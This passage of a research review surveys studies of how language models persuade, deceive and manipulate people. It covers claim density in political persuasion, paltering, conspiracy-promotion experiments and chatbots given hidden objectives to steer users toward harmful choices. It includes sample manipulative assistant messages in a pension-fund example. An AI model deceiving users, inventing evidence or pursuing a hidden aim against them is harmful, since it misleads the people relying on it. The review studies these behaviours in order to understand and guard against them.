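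People rated logical reasons as the most persuasive technique, with an average of 1.9, and threats as the most coercive, with 6.6. Flattery scored 3.6 and guilt 4.5. A cluster analysis, which groups similar ratings, placed 18 techniques mainly on the persuasive side and 12 mainly on the manipulative or coercive side. The remaining ten, which include emotional pleas, promised rewards and references to social norms, did not clearly fit either group. People disagreed even about apparently simple cases, with more than a third of the ratings of "present logical reasons" falling on the manipulative or coercive side.

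Muir and colleagues found that people saw manipulative techniques as the least covert. They had predicted the opposite, in line with definitions that treat hidden influence as the mark of manipulation. On a scale where 7 means well hidden, being friendly and helpful scored 5.1 and threats scored 1.7. The instructions may explain part of this result, because participants already knew that the speaker wanted something from them, and a friendly manner can disguise that purpose while a threat necessarily reveals it.

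The main scale also treats manipulation as the midpoint between persuasion and coercion. An average near 4 could mean that most people thought a technique was manipulative, or that some thought it was persuasive and others thought it was coercive. Participants were also only guessing what would work on them. They expected friendliness to succeed more often than threats, but Muir and colleagues cite a review that found a correlation of just 0.42 between how effective people think messages are and how effective they actually are.

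### Trust, leverage and emotion

Trust, leverage and emotion are a convenient way to group mechanisms that both schemes arrange differently. Trust works through whom a person relies on, leverage through what they stand to gain or lose, and emotion through how they feel. An older list includes all three but doesn't treat them as a set. According to *Artificial Influence* (2023), Hovland and colleagues argued in 1953 that persuasion depends on the communicator, including their trustworthiness and ability to offer incentives, and on whether the content arouses emotion. Their other factors were the audience's predispositions and how long the effect lasts.

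The table shows roughly where the entries in the two newer schemes belong, with argument added because the trio leaves it out.

| Channel | El-Sayed and colleagues | Muir and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Trust and rapport; anthropomorphism; false expertise | Rapport and liking; appeals to authority |
| Leverage | Threats; promised rewards; alteration of the choice environment | Negotiating; threats and contractual terms |
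| Emotion | Guilt and fear; simulated feelings | Appeals to emotion |
| Argument | No entry | Appeals to logic |

Some entries don't fit in one row. Social proof can work through any of the channels. "Most savers chose this fund" relies on a person's trust in other people's judgement, while "your friends will think you're a fool" threatens her standing and may also make her ashamed. Personalisation can be added to a message in any channel.

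### Which channel, and how honestly?

Deception can work through several channels, so it isn't a channel in the same sense as trust. A model's lie about a fund's fees works through argument, a lie about its own qualifications through trust, and a lie about a deadline through leverage. The heading "manipulative strategies" also makes sorting difficult, because it already judges the influence to be wrong. El-Sayed and colleagues list fear under this heading as something a model stirs up by exaggerating dangers, so an accurate warning that rightly alarms someone has no obvious place in the classification.

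Such cases are easier to sort by considering separately which channel a message uses and whether it uses that channel honestly. An honest message here is one that is literally true, includes whatever would change the person's decision, arouses only feelings that suit the situation, and doesn't conceal whose interests it serves. The taxonomy in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) likewise starts with whether something is manipulation at all.

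In this example, an AI assistant tries to get Nadia to move her £10,000 of retirement savings from Fund A to Fund B. Fund B holds much the same shares and charges £100 a year less, but leaving Fund A costs £150, so she would be ahead only after eighteen months. She knows that the company selling Fund B runs the assistant. In every row except the first, she also knows about the £150 cost. Participants in a study by Akbulut and colleagues made a similar decision, dividing a hypothetical sum (£1,000 in Britain) between a stable fund and a riskier one.

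| Channel | Honest version | Manipulative version |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | "Fund B costs £100 a year less for much the same shares. Leaving Fund A costs £150, so you'd be ahead after eighteen months." | "Fund B costs £100 a year less for much the same shares." |
| Trust | "The independent adviser you hired last year recommended Fund B too. Her report is in your files." | "I'm a qualified adviser, and I've come to care about you. Please trust me." |
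| Emotion | "I can see why paying an extra £100 a year for nothing annoys you. Moving would put a stop to it." | "Every year you stay in Fund A, you let your children down." |
| Leverage, by an offer | "If you move by 30 June, we'll pay the £150 for you." | "We'll pay the £150, but only if you move tonight." (The real deadline is 30 June.) |
| Leverage, by arranging the choice | "I've ticked Fund B on the form because it's cheaper. To stay in Fund A, tick the other box." | "I've booked your move for Friday. To cancel it, post us a signed letter." |
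| Tailoring, added to argument or emotion | "You plan to leave this money alone for ten years. You'd save about £1,000 in fees, less the £150." | "Your father lost his savings in a crash. Do you want Fund A to do that to you?" |

Moving would probably suit Nadia, since she is saving for the long term, so any of the manipulative messages could leave her richer. They are still objectionable because of how they treat her reasoning. The last one is particularly unfair because the two funds hold much the same shares, so a crash would hit both about equally hard.

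Placing the messages in the two schemes takes some judgement, since neither team designed its categories for this purpose.

| Channel | Honest, El-Sayed and colleagues | Manipulative, El-Sayed and colleagues | Honest, Muir and colleagues | Manipulative, Muir and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | No entry | Choice environment (cherry-picking) | Logic | Logic |
| Trust | No clear entry | Deception; trust and rapport; anthropomorphism | Authority | Authority; rapport and liking |
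| Emotion | Trust and rapport (simulated empathy) | Manipulative strategies (guilt) | Emotion | Emotion |
| Offer | Manipulative strategies (rewards) | Deception; manipulative strategies | Negotiating | Negotiating |
| Arranged choice | Choice environment (default) | Choice environment (default) | No entry | No entry |
| Tailoring | Personalisation | Personalisation; manipulative strategies (fear) | Logic | Emotion |

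Muir and colleagues mostly sort strategies by channel. In their scheme, the full case for Fund B and the version that leaves out the £150 are both appeals to logic, and the real deadline and the invented one are both negotiating. Their definition of pressure mentions deceptive behaviour, but lying is not a separate strategy. This limits what the ratings can show. Participants put "remind of scarcity" on the persuasive side, but they would probably think worse of someone who had invented the scarcity.

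The scheme of El-Sayed and colleagues is better for identifying dishonest messages, but it is harder to apply to honest ones. The genuine offer to pay Nadia's £150 belongs, if anywhere, under promises and rewards, which they list as a manipulative strategy even though they note that a kept promise isn't deceptive. Defaults are also a problem, because the scheme puts the ticked box and the signed letter in the same category. In later work, Akbulut and colleagues, who include El-Sayed, treat nudging people by rearranging their options as related to manipulation but distinct from it.

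An assistant can be honest and still influence someone wrongly. Suppose it told Nadia that it would stop helping with her pension unless she moved her money, and meant it. She would have a true picture of her situation, but she would still have reason to resent the message because the assistant was using leverage against her. One scheme lists threats as a manipulative strategy, and the other lists them under pressure.

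### The trouble with counting tactics

When the assistant says it is a qualified adviser who has come to care about Nadia, it claims false expertise, asserts a relationship and simulates a feeling. The message fits three of the six mechanisms, so a researcher has to decide whether to count it once or three times. Suppose that, out of 100 replies, 20 contain one tactic each and 10 contain three each. The assistant used a tactic in 30% of its replies, but it used 50 tactics in total. A study that reports the percentage of replies can't be compared with one that reports the total number of tactics.

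Akbulut and colleagues report the overall share of replies with at least one of eight manipulative cues, as well as the share with each cue. A reply that appeals to both guilt and fear counts once in the overall rate and once in each cue's rate, so adding up the separate rates would overstate how many replies were manipulative.

It is hard to sort these mechanisms into categories that don't overlap. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that one feature can contribute to several mechanisms, and they list each feature only where they think it fits best. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) contains another table of manipulation mechanisms, with a note that they are not mutually exclusive and that systems can combine them.

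Counting persuasive techniques is almost useless when the list of techniques is very broad. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated everyday conversations with five language models and checked the replies against a list of 40 persuasive techniques. They found at least one technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies. The list includes logical appeals, which appeared in 69% of replies, and encouragement, so it would be hard to give useful advice without using something on it. Poungpeth and colleagues also point out that a message can contain a technique without being persuasive.

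Counts of particular techniques are more informative. In the same study, encouragement appeared in 53% of replies about mental health, compared with 20% overall. These figures depend on whether readers can recognise each technique reliably. To test this, the researchers had two experts label 53 replies before a language model labelled the full set of conversations. They measured the experts' agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.85 when all the decisions were pooled, but only 0.60 when averaged across techniques, which gives rare techniques as much weight as common ones. The experts agreed well on the most common techniques and less well on some of the others.

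Honesty is even harder to label, because the evidence is often outside the conversation. "Fund B costs £100 a year less for much the same shares" is true, and it would be fair if leaving Fund A were free. But leaving costs £150, and someone who read only the transcript couldn't know that.

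## Persuading with facts and arguments

El-Sayed and colleagues' map does not include plain argument, but in experiments on political opinion, models have changed people's views the most by giving them facts, or at least claims that sound like facts.

In the largest test, which ran from December 2024 to May 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 language models. The three experiments covered 707 policy positions from left and right. Participants could collect their fee and leave after two exchanges, but on average they stayed for seven, or about nine minutes.

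### Eight instructions

In each conversation, a computer randomly gave the model one of eight instructions:

- Information: present a lot of facts and evidence.
- Deep canvassing: draw out the person's views and listen before arguing.
- Storytelling: share personal experiences and build a narrative.
- Norms: show that other people, especially similar ones, agree.
- Moral reframing: connect the position to the person's own values.
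- Debate: combine rhetorical techniques from debates in the British Parliament.
- Mega: read descriptions of all the above and use any or none of them.
- Basic: be as persuasive as possible.

The basic instruction shifted opinion by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the information instruction shifted it by 10.6. The next most effective instruction beat the basic one by only 1.4 points. Deep canvassing and moral reframing did worse than giving the model no strategy.

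The experiment compared models told to use these strategies, and providing information persuaded people most. This doesn't mean that facts persuade better than stories in general. Campaigners developed deep canvassing for humans who talk to voters, and a model may be bad at it. A chatbot also has no personal experiences to share.

### Bigger models, further training and personal details

Hackenburg and colleagues also varied the model itself. The table shows how many points each change added.

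| Change | Points added | Shift without it |
|---|---|---|
| Information instruction instead of the basic one | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Ten times as much computation in initial training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, with different later training | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| Picking the most persuasive reply, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Picking the most persuasive reply, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Giving the model personal details | 0.4 | 8.5 |

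The estimate that a hundredfold increase in computation adds 3.2 points comes from a line fitted across models of very different sizes. The difference between the two versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, is larger than that. The two versions were probably about the same size, so the difference must come mainly from what OpenAI did after the initial training.

The researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift somebody's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one predicted to shift their opinion most. This increased the opinion shift produced by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. People can run models of that size on a laptop, so limits that large companies place on their own chatbots wouldn't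 stop somebody from building a persuasive one. A much simpler method, training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful conversations, made no detectable difference.

### More claims, and more false ones

The successful conditions all had a high claim density, which is the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. "Rents rose by 8% last year" would count, while "tenants deserve better" would not. GPT-4o counted 466,769 such claims in more than 91,000 conversations, and in a sample of messages its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers.

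The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under the information instruction and fewer than 10 under the others. Across the eight instructions, claim density and persuasion correlated at 0.77, and each extra claim corresponded to about 0.3 points of opinion change. With only eight instructions to compare, the correlation's 95% interval is wide, from 0.09 to 0.99. Across all combinations of model, training and instruction, claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion that the design could explain.

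Another version of GPT-4o, with access to web search, then rated the accuracy of every claim from 0 to 100. The researchers counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate, a fairly lenient threshold, and 81% met it. Accuracy varied widely by model and instruction. When the newer GPT-4o had the information instruction, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. The same instruction lowered GPT-4.5's accuracy from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one but about 12.5 points less accurate.

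Finally, the researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive settings would produce a shift of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had disagreed beforehand. These conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, in the average conversation. They therefore contained more than three times as many accurate claims as usual and about seven times as many inaccurate ones.

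Accuracy doesn't have to fall as persuasion rises. The imitation training raised the accuracy of claims by about five points without changing persuasion. The falsehoods themselves don't seem to cause the increase in persuasion, since telling a model to fabricate information didn't make it more persuasive. A likelier explanation for the link is that a model told to produce 25 facts runs out of good ones.

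### The same instruction in newer models

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave newer models the same information instruction and found that it had no overall advantage. Their 19,145 participants discussed either a $15 minimum wage in the United States or lower college fees for immigrants living there illegally. The outcome was the share of people who took the chatbot's side, so the figures aren't comparable with the opinion shifts above.

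GPT-5 raised that share by 20 percentage points when simply asked to persuade, but by 11 when given the information instruction. GPT-4.1 had shown a smaller drop, from 17 points to 13, in an earlier experiment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 each raised the share by about three points more with the instruction than without it, but the margins of error are wide enough that this could be chance.

Chen and colleagues then had a language model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten strategies. Conversations that relied heavily on named sources and numbers changed attitudes no more than others did. Conversations in which the chatbot suggested a concrete action, such as phoning a state representative, changed them most. The suggestions may not have caused the change, because a chatbot has more reason to suggest a phone call to someone whose attitude is already changing. Citing sources also differs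 from making many claims, since a reply can contain ten claims and no source.

The drop for GPT models is harder to attribute to other causes, because a computer assigned the instructions at random. Telling a model to argue with facts worked well for the models of early 2025, but it doesn't work on every model.

### Models against trained persuaders

If models persuade by supplying information, they should have an advantage over people, because they can write out facts much faster. Earlier comparisons of the two gave mixed results, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the variation to differences in context. Many studies also gave the human persuaders little reason to try hard.

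In a later study by the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations. The 6,923 people to be persuaded didn't know whether a person or a model was writing to them. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and in the three experiments on political opinion they were told to persuade with information.

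The human persuaders ranged from random members of an online survey panel to professional canvassers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations. One group was selected through a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another consisted of elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the ten policy positions that everyone argued for. They had about eight paid hours to prepare, and the top prize was £1,000.

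| Human persuaders | Number | Their shift, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The lead over coached debaters comes from the second experiment alone, where the models did slightly better than in the pooled figures. No individual beat the models' average of 13.9 points in the first two experiments. The highest estimate for any person was 9.9 points, for a coached debater.

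Coaching took two four-hour sessions. The debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how far each of their conversations had shifted opinion, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with 54% more claims, but their improvement of 1.0 point was too small to distinguish from chance.

### What the speed limit shows

An unrestricted model wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. The researchers therefore added a slowed version of the AI that waited as long as a debater would and wrote messages of about the same length. Under these limits, the AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from the AI being 1.7 points behind to 1.6 points ahead.

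Participants were randomly assigned to the fast or slow version, so the speed limit caused the 4.2-point difference between the two. But the limit made messages shorter, which left less room for facts, examples, explanation and answers to what the person had just said. Participants rated the slowed AI about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. Their ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell by roughly half as much. This suggests that the loss of information mattered more than the loss of warmth, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the number of claims.

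The evidence that claim density makes messages more persuasive is correlational. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words when the researchers included both in the analysis. But the number of claims was not randomly assigned, and persuaders who know more facts may also choose better ones or explain them more clearly.

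The slowed AI doesn't fit this account very well. It still made about 12 claims per conversation, while the coached debaters made about 4.6, judging from the reported increase of 1.6 claims, or 54%. If only the number of claims mattered, the slowed AI should have beaten the debaters, but it only tied with them. The debaters may have compensated by choosing or timing their arguments better.

### Raising real money

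For the donation experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Each participant talked with either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The researchers told the model to explain what individual donations achieve.

Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the model raised it by 21.3 pence. The share of people who gave something was six percentage points higher with the model than with the canvassers, and those who gave donated about 13 pence more each.

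It is less clear that facts made the difference here. Participants rated the model higher than the canvassers on all seven tactics the researchers asked about, but the gap was smaller for information about what donations achieve than for helping participants plan how to act and building up from small commitments. The model had only one instruction, so we don't know how it would have done with an emotional appeal. We also don't know how the canvassers would have done face to face, since they had to type.

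### Is it the confidence?

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation for why models are more persuasive than people. They paid participants for correct answers to ten two-choice quiz questions. Some participants worked alone, while others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a human persuader who earned money for winning them over. For each question, a computer randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer.

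People working alone got 70.2% of the questions right. The table shows how the others did.

| Persuader | Accuracy when it argued for the right answer | Accuracy when it argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

Overall, people chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. Claude helped people more than the human persuaders did when it argued for the right answer, but also misled them more when it argued for a wrong one.

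Claude wrote about 70 words per question, while the humans wrote 14. But when Liu and colleagues tested several features of the messages together, length didn't clearly account for the gap in persuasion. The only feature that clearly accounted for any of it was the density of maximisers, words such as "completely" and "totally" that express extreme certainty. These explained about 1.4 points of the nearly eight-point gap. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 used maximisers even more often than Claude but had no clear overall advantage over humans.

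In their study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether sounding certain explains the models' advantage. The models used fewer maximisers (words like "completely") than the humans, and adjusting for confident and cautious wording didn't reduce the models' lead. Sounding certain may help in a trivia quiz, where there is little to argue about, but it doesn't explain why models beat debaters on policy.

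### Is persuasion by facts rational persuasion?

A model that persuades people by giving them facts is persuading them rationally only if the claims are true and relevant to the question, the model has selected them fairly, and people have time to check them.

The accuracy of AI persuaders' claims varies a great deal. Most claims in the 2025 experiments passed the fact-check, but the share fell where models were most persuasive. In the study with expert persuaders, some models were more accurate than the humans and others far less. Participants couldn't tell which persuaders were inaccurate. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was linked as closely to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones.

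The fact-checkers judged whether claims were correct, but nobody measured whether they were relevant. For example, the year in which a country introduced its first minimum wage is easy to check, but it doesn't help decide whether to raise the wage now. Participants did credit the faster AI with stronger arguments, but they might also have been impressed by many claims about side issues.

The researchers told every persuader which side to take, so the design ruled out a fair selection of facts. Checking claims one by one doesn't reveal what was left out, so a model could score 100 for accuracy and still be as one-sided as the civil servant's briefing on the railway. Human debaters also choose which facts to present, but they have fewer to choose from.

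Participants had little time to check the model's claims. An unrestricted model made about 37 claims in a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, or one every 23 seconds. Its replies came to roughly 1,900 words, which would take an average reader about eight minutes to read, leaving six minutes to think about the claims and write their own messages. Participants could reject claims that sounded implausible or contradicted something they knew, but they could hardly look up all 37.

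### The reply that people are reasoning well

These findings don't show that the participants were irrational, since good reasoners also change their minds when they learn something new. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which voters were easier to persuade about candidates they knew little about, and messages with more information persuaded them more. We would expect both results if people were weighing evidence. People can also reason well without checking every claim, as when they trust doctors and encyclopaedias.

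Probability theory supports part of this reply. Suppose Priya thinks there is a 50% chance that a congestion charge would cut pollution in her city. She then learns a fact that is 1.2 times as likely if the charge works as if it doesn't. Her odds should rise from 1 to 1.2, a probability of about 55%. Ten independent facts of the same strength would raise her odds to about 6.2, a probability of 86%. On this view, people should be persuaded more by someone who makes more claims, and the correlation between claim density and persuasion is a sign of good reasoning.

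But this calculation assumes that Priya comes across the facts by chance. Suppose instead that a model has searched thousands of documents for facts in favour of the charge. It could probably find ten even if the charge were useless, so the ten facts are almost no evidence that the charge works. If Priya knows how the model chose them, she should stay close to 50%. She should move further only if the facts are better than those an advocate could find for a bad policy, and she can't judge that by counting them.

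The quiz offers better evidence that people can tell good arguments from bad ones. People working alone got about 30% of the questions wrong, and Claude's truthful arguments removed about two-fifths of those errors. Its arguments for wrong answers changed only about a fifth of the answers people would otherwise have got right, so relative to the room for change, the truthful arguments were nearly twice as effective. People also became warier after staying confident in a right answer while Claude argued for a wrong one, going along with Claude 61% of the time, down from 73%. Still, quiz questions have definite answers that people may already half know, whereas someone discussing housing policy has less to go on and may never catch the model in a mistake.

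Hackenburg and colleagues also note that much ordinary political advocacy is selective or misleading, so people might end up better informed by an AI persuader than by whatever it replaced. That could well be true, but it concerns only outcome harm. A person can learn more from an AI than from a leaflet and still be misled about how strong the case is.

The amount of process harm depends partly on why additional claims persuade people. Each claim might add a little evidence, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. Both are compatible with rational persuasion if the claims are sound. But people might also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case must be strong, without weighing them. In that case the model would be exploiting a mental shortcut, which is one of the two conditions in El-Sayed and colleagues' definition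 of manipulation. The existing data aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. Researchers could test the last one by giving one group ten relevant claims and another group the same ten plus twenty true but irrelevant ones. If the irrelevant claims made the case more persuasive, people would be responding to the number of claims.

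## Deception: false claims and hidden aims

A chatbot deceives someone if it causes her to hold a false belief, which it can do without saying anything false. It can also pursue an aim that she doesn't know about, whether or not what it tells her is accurate. Suppose Omar asks a chatbot about a used car:

- False claim: The dealer's chatbot, plainly labelled as the dealer's, says the car has had one owner. It has had four.
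- Selected truths: The same chatbot says the car passed its inspection last month and has new tyres. Both statements are true, but it leaves out that a garage rebuilt the car after a crash.
- Hidden aim: A chatbot on a comparison site earns a commission from the dealer and doesn't mention it. It tells Omar everything relevant about the car, including the crash, and recommends it because it really is the best one he can afford.

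On the comparison site, Omar learns the truth about the car, but he might have checked the advice more carefully if he had known about the commission. Each problem also requires a different kind of check. Omar could catch the false claim by looking at the ownership record. To spot the omission, he would need to know the car's history or think to ask about it. He couldn't discover the commission from the conversation, because the evidence is in a contract.

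### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that a brief conversation with a language model could lastingly weaken belief in a conspiracy theory. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) extended this finding to theories that were still emerging about the 2024 attempts to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 killing of Charlie Kirk.

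These results could mean that conversation favours the truth, or that models persuade people of whatever they argue for. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans that tested this. Participants described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then talked to a model that was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. The model was allowed to make things up in every experiment except the third. The table shows the average change in belief, and how many of the model's claims were false when it argued for the theory.

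| Experiment and model | Arguing for | Arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| 2. Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| 3. GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| 4. Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| 4. Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| 4. Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

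In the first two experiments, the model raised belief about as much as it lowered it, on average. But the truth had one advantage in the first experiment, where 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Arguing for a theory persuaded many people that it might have some truth to it, while arguing against it led a smaller number to mostly give it up.

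OpenAI's ordinary safeguards on GPT-4o made little difference. The standard model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, as often as the version without safeguards. Costello and colleagues had more success when they told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It then raised belief by 4.6 points instead of 11.9 when arguing for the theory, but lowered belief about as much as before when arguing against it.

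Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model didn't follow its instructions. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't, often because it started presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. In the rest, the model still had 64% of the effect of standard GPT-4o.

An operator who wanted to mislead people would leave such an instruction out. Even without it, GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that the researchers also tested in the fourth experiment, mostly didn't promote the theory. It had permission to invent evidence, but it argued for the theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was supposed to. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and declined to take part in most of the others. People assigned to hear the case for their theory ended up believing it 14 points less.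 The other three models in that experiment complied in 88% to 97% of conversations, so more capable models don't automatically resist in this way.

### Correcting the false belief

After the first experiment, some participants had heard the model argue for their theory. The researchers told them it had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second experiment it fell by 15.4 points and again ended below the starting level. One participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from planes to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after the model argued for it, and fell to 10 after the correction.

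This test of correction was about as favourable as possible. The correction came within minutes, and the researchers had the transcript and knew the model had argued for a theory that was probably false. Someone misled at home might believe the theory for months before anybody contradicted it. Some participants may also have given a low final rating to avoid looking gullible.

People were more cautious about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Among those who heard the case against the theory, the share willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22. Claude and Grok, which had raised private belief by more than 20 points, increased the share willing to post in favour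 by only about nine points each, and neither increase was clearly distinguishable from zero. Perhaps people set a higher standard for what they share because a false post could embarrass them. Participants didn't publish their posts, so the experiment measured only intentions.

### Misleading with true statements

Claude made false claims about half as often as Grok or Gemini but raised belief at least as much. Even when instructed to be accurate, GPT-4o made people more confident in theories that a fact-check had rated 91% false and 2% true. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression.

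For example, a model arguing that planes spray mind-altering chemicals could truthfully say that the CIA once tested drugs on people without their knowledge, and that some governments have seeded clouds to make rain. The CIA tests show that a government agency once did something similar, but they are hardly evidence about what the trails behind planes contain. A reader who learns both facts, but not that the trails are mostly frozen water vapour, may reasonably begin to wonder whether the claim is true.

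A model doesn't need a high rate of false claims to raise belief in a theory, which suggests how far paltering can go. In the quarter of conversations where the model's claims for the theory were most accurate, belief still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. The model wasn't randomly assigned to be accurate within each experiment, so the theories in these conversations may have been easier to defend with facts.

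Checking claims one at a time can't expose this, just as it couldn't expose the civil servant's one-sided briefing on the railway. Somebody can correct a false claim by showing that it is false, but they can't correct a selective case without knowing what the model left out.

### Eight deceptive strategies

Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, produced a more detailed classification. They collected 3,360 arguments that models from four developers had written with permission to deceive. Human and AI coders looked for deceptive patterns, and five experts reduced these to eight strategies. Each strategy distorts information in one of three ways:

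- Falsification covers information manipulation, such as invented statistics, and authority misuse, such as an endorsement that an expert never gave.
- Concealment covers uncertainty exploitation, which keeps a claim vague and challenges others to disprove it, and appeals to social norms, which offer popularity instead of evidence.
- Equivocation covers logical fallacies, topic manipulation (changing the subject or attacking opponents), emotional manipulation, and manipulative framing through loaded words.

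The scheme is hard to match to Omar's three cases. Information manipulation includes both inventing figures and quoting real ones selectively, so a result for that strategy doesn't show which of the two persuaded people. And because the researchers classified messages by their content, the scheme has no category for a hidden aim such as the comparison site's commission.

To test the strategies, Yeo and colleagues randomly divided 602 people into ten groups. Eight groups read arguments that each used a single strategy, one read arguments that combined three, and one read purely factual arguments. Each person read ten arguments of 250 to 300 words, half supporting their existing view and half opposing it, and rated their agreement before and after each one.

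When an argument opposed people's views, information manipulation moved them in the intended direction 69.7% of the time, and uncertainty exploitation did so 57.3% of the time. These were the only two strategies that changed opposing views significantly more than factual arguments did. People who knew more about the topic changed their views less.

This seems to conflict with Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 finding that telling a model to fabricate information didn't make it more persuasive. One possible reason is that Yeo and colleagues chose subjects on which many people had no firm opinion, such as space tourism, and gave each participant a single short text. An invented figure may stand out more in a short text than in a long conversation full of other claims. However, each group had only about 60 people, and those given the same topic and side all read the same text, so some of the difference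 between strategies could come from how good those particular texts were.

### Believing the story but not the numbers

The researchers also asked ten people to think aloud as they read. One participant strongly opposed a ban on selling petrol cars. The argument for the ban included an invented claim that electric vehicles would cut toxic emissions by more than 90%. The participant doubted the figure but said, "I guess it could be like that", and moved to neutral on the ban. Another called a statistic "too absurdly high" but found the situation believable without it.

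Accepting an argument after rejecting one of its numbers can be reasonable. Electric cars have no exhaust fumes, and a reader who ignores the 90% can still learn something from being reminded of that. But the invented number may still influence her if she uses it as a starting point and assumes the true figure must be lower, say 60%. She also doesn't know what a fair account would have said about costs or charging points.

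A warning that a figure is dubious might therefore do little for readers like these, who already suspect it. The corrections in the conspiracy experiments went further by explaining what was wrong with the claims and giving people a different account to replace the false one, such as that the trails behind planes are condensation.

### When the aim is hidden

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested chatbots that worked against the user's interests. They gave 233 people imaginary decisions about either money, such as which product to buy, or emotional problems, such as how to handle a conflict. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked to a chatbot, and rated them again.

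Some participants talked to a neutral chatbot that tried to help. Others talked to one with a hidden objective of steering them towards a harmful option. A third group talked to a chatbot that had the same hidden objective and a set of established psychological strategies, including guilt trips, charm and false urgency. The table shows how often people switched to a harmful option.

| Chatbot | Money | Emotional problems |
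|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden objective | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden objective and strategies | 59.6% | 41.5% |

(In their abstract, Sabour and colleagues give 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two financial figures, which makes the gap somewhat smaller but still large.)

Adding the strategies made no detectable difference to these rates. This suggests that somebody who wants a manipulative chatbot doesn't need to know any psychology, because they can write the objective into the system prompt and leave the model to work out how to achieve it. The result also means a company can't make a chatbot safe just by removing instructions to use guilt or urgency. A reviewer would need to check what goal the operator has given the chatbot.

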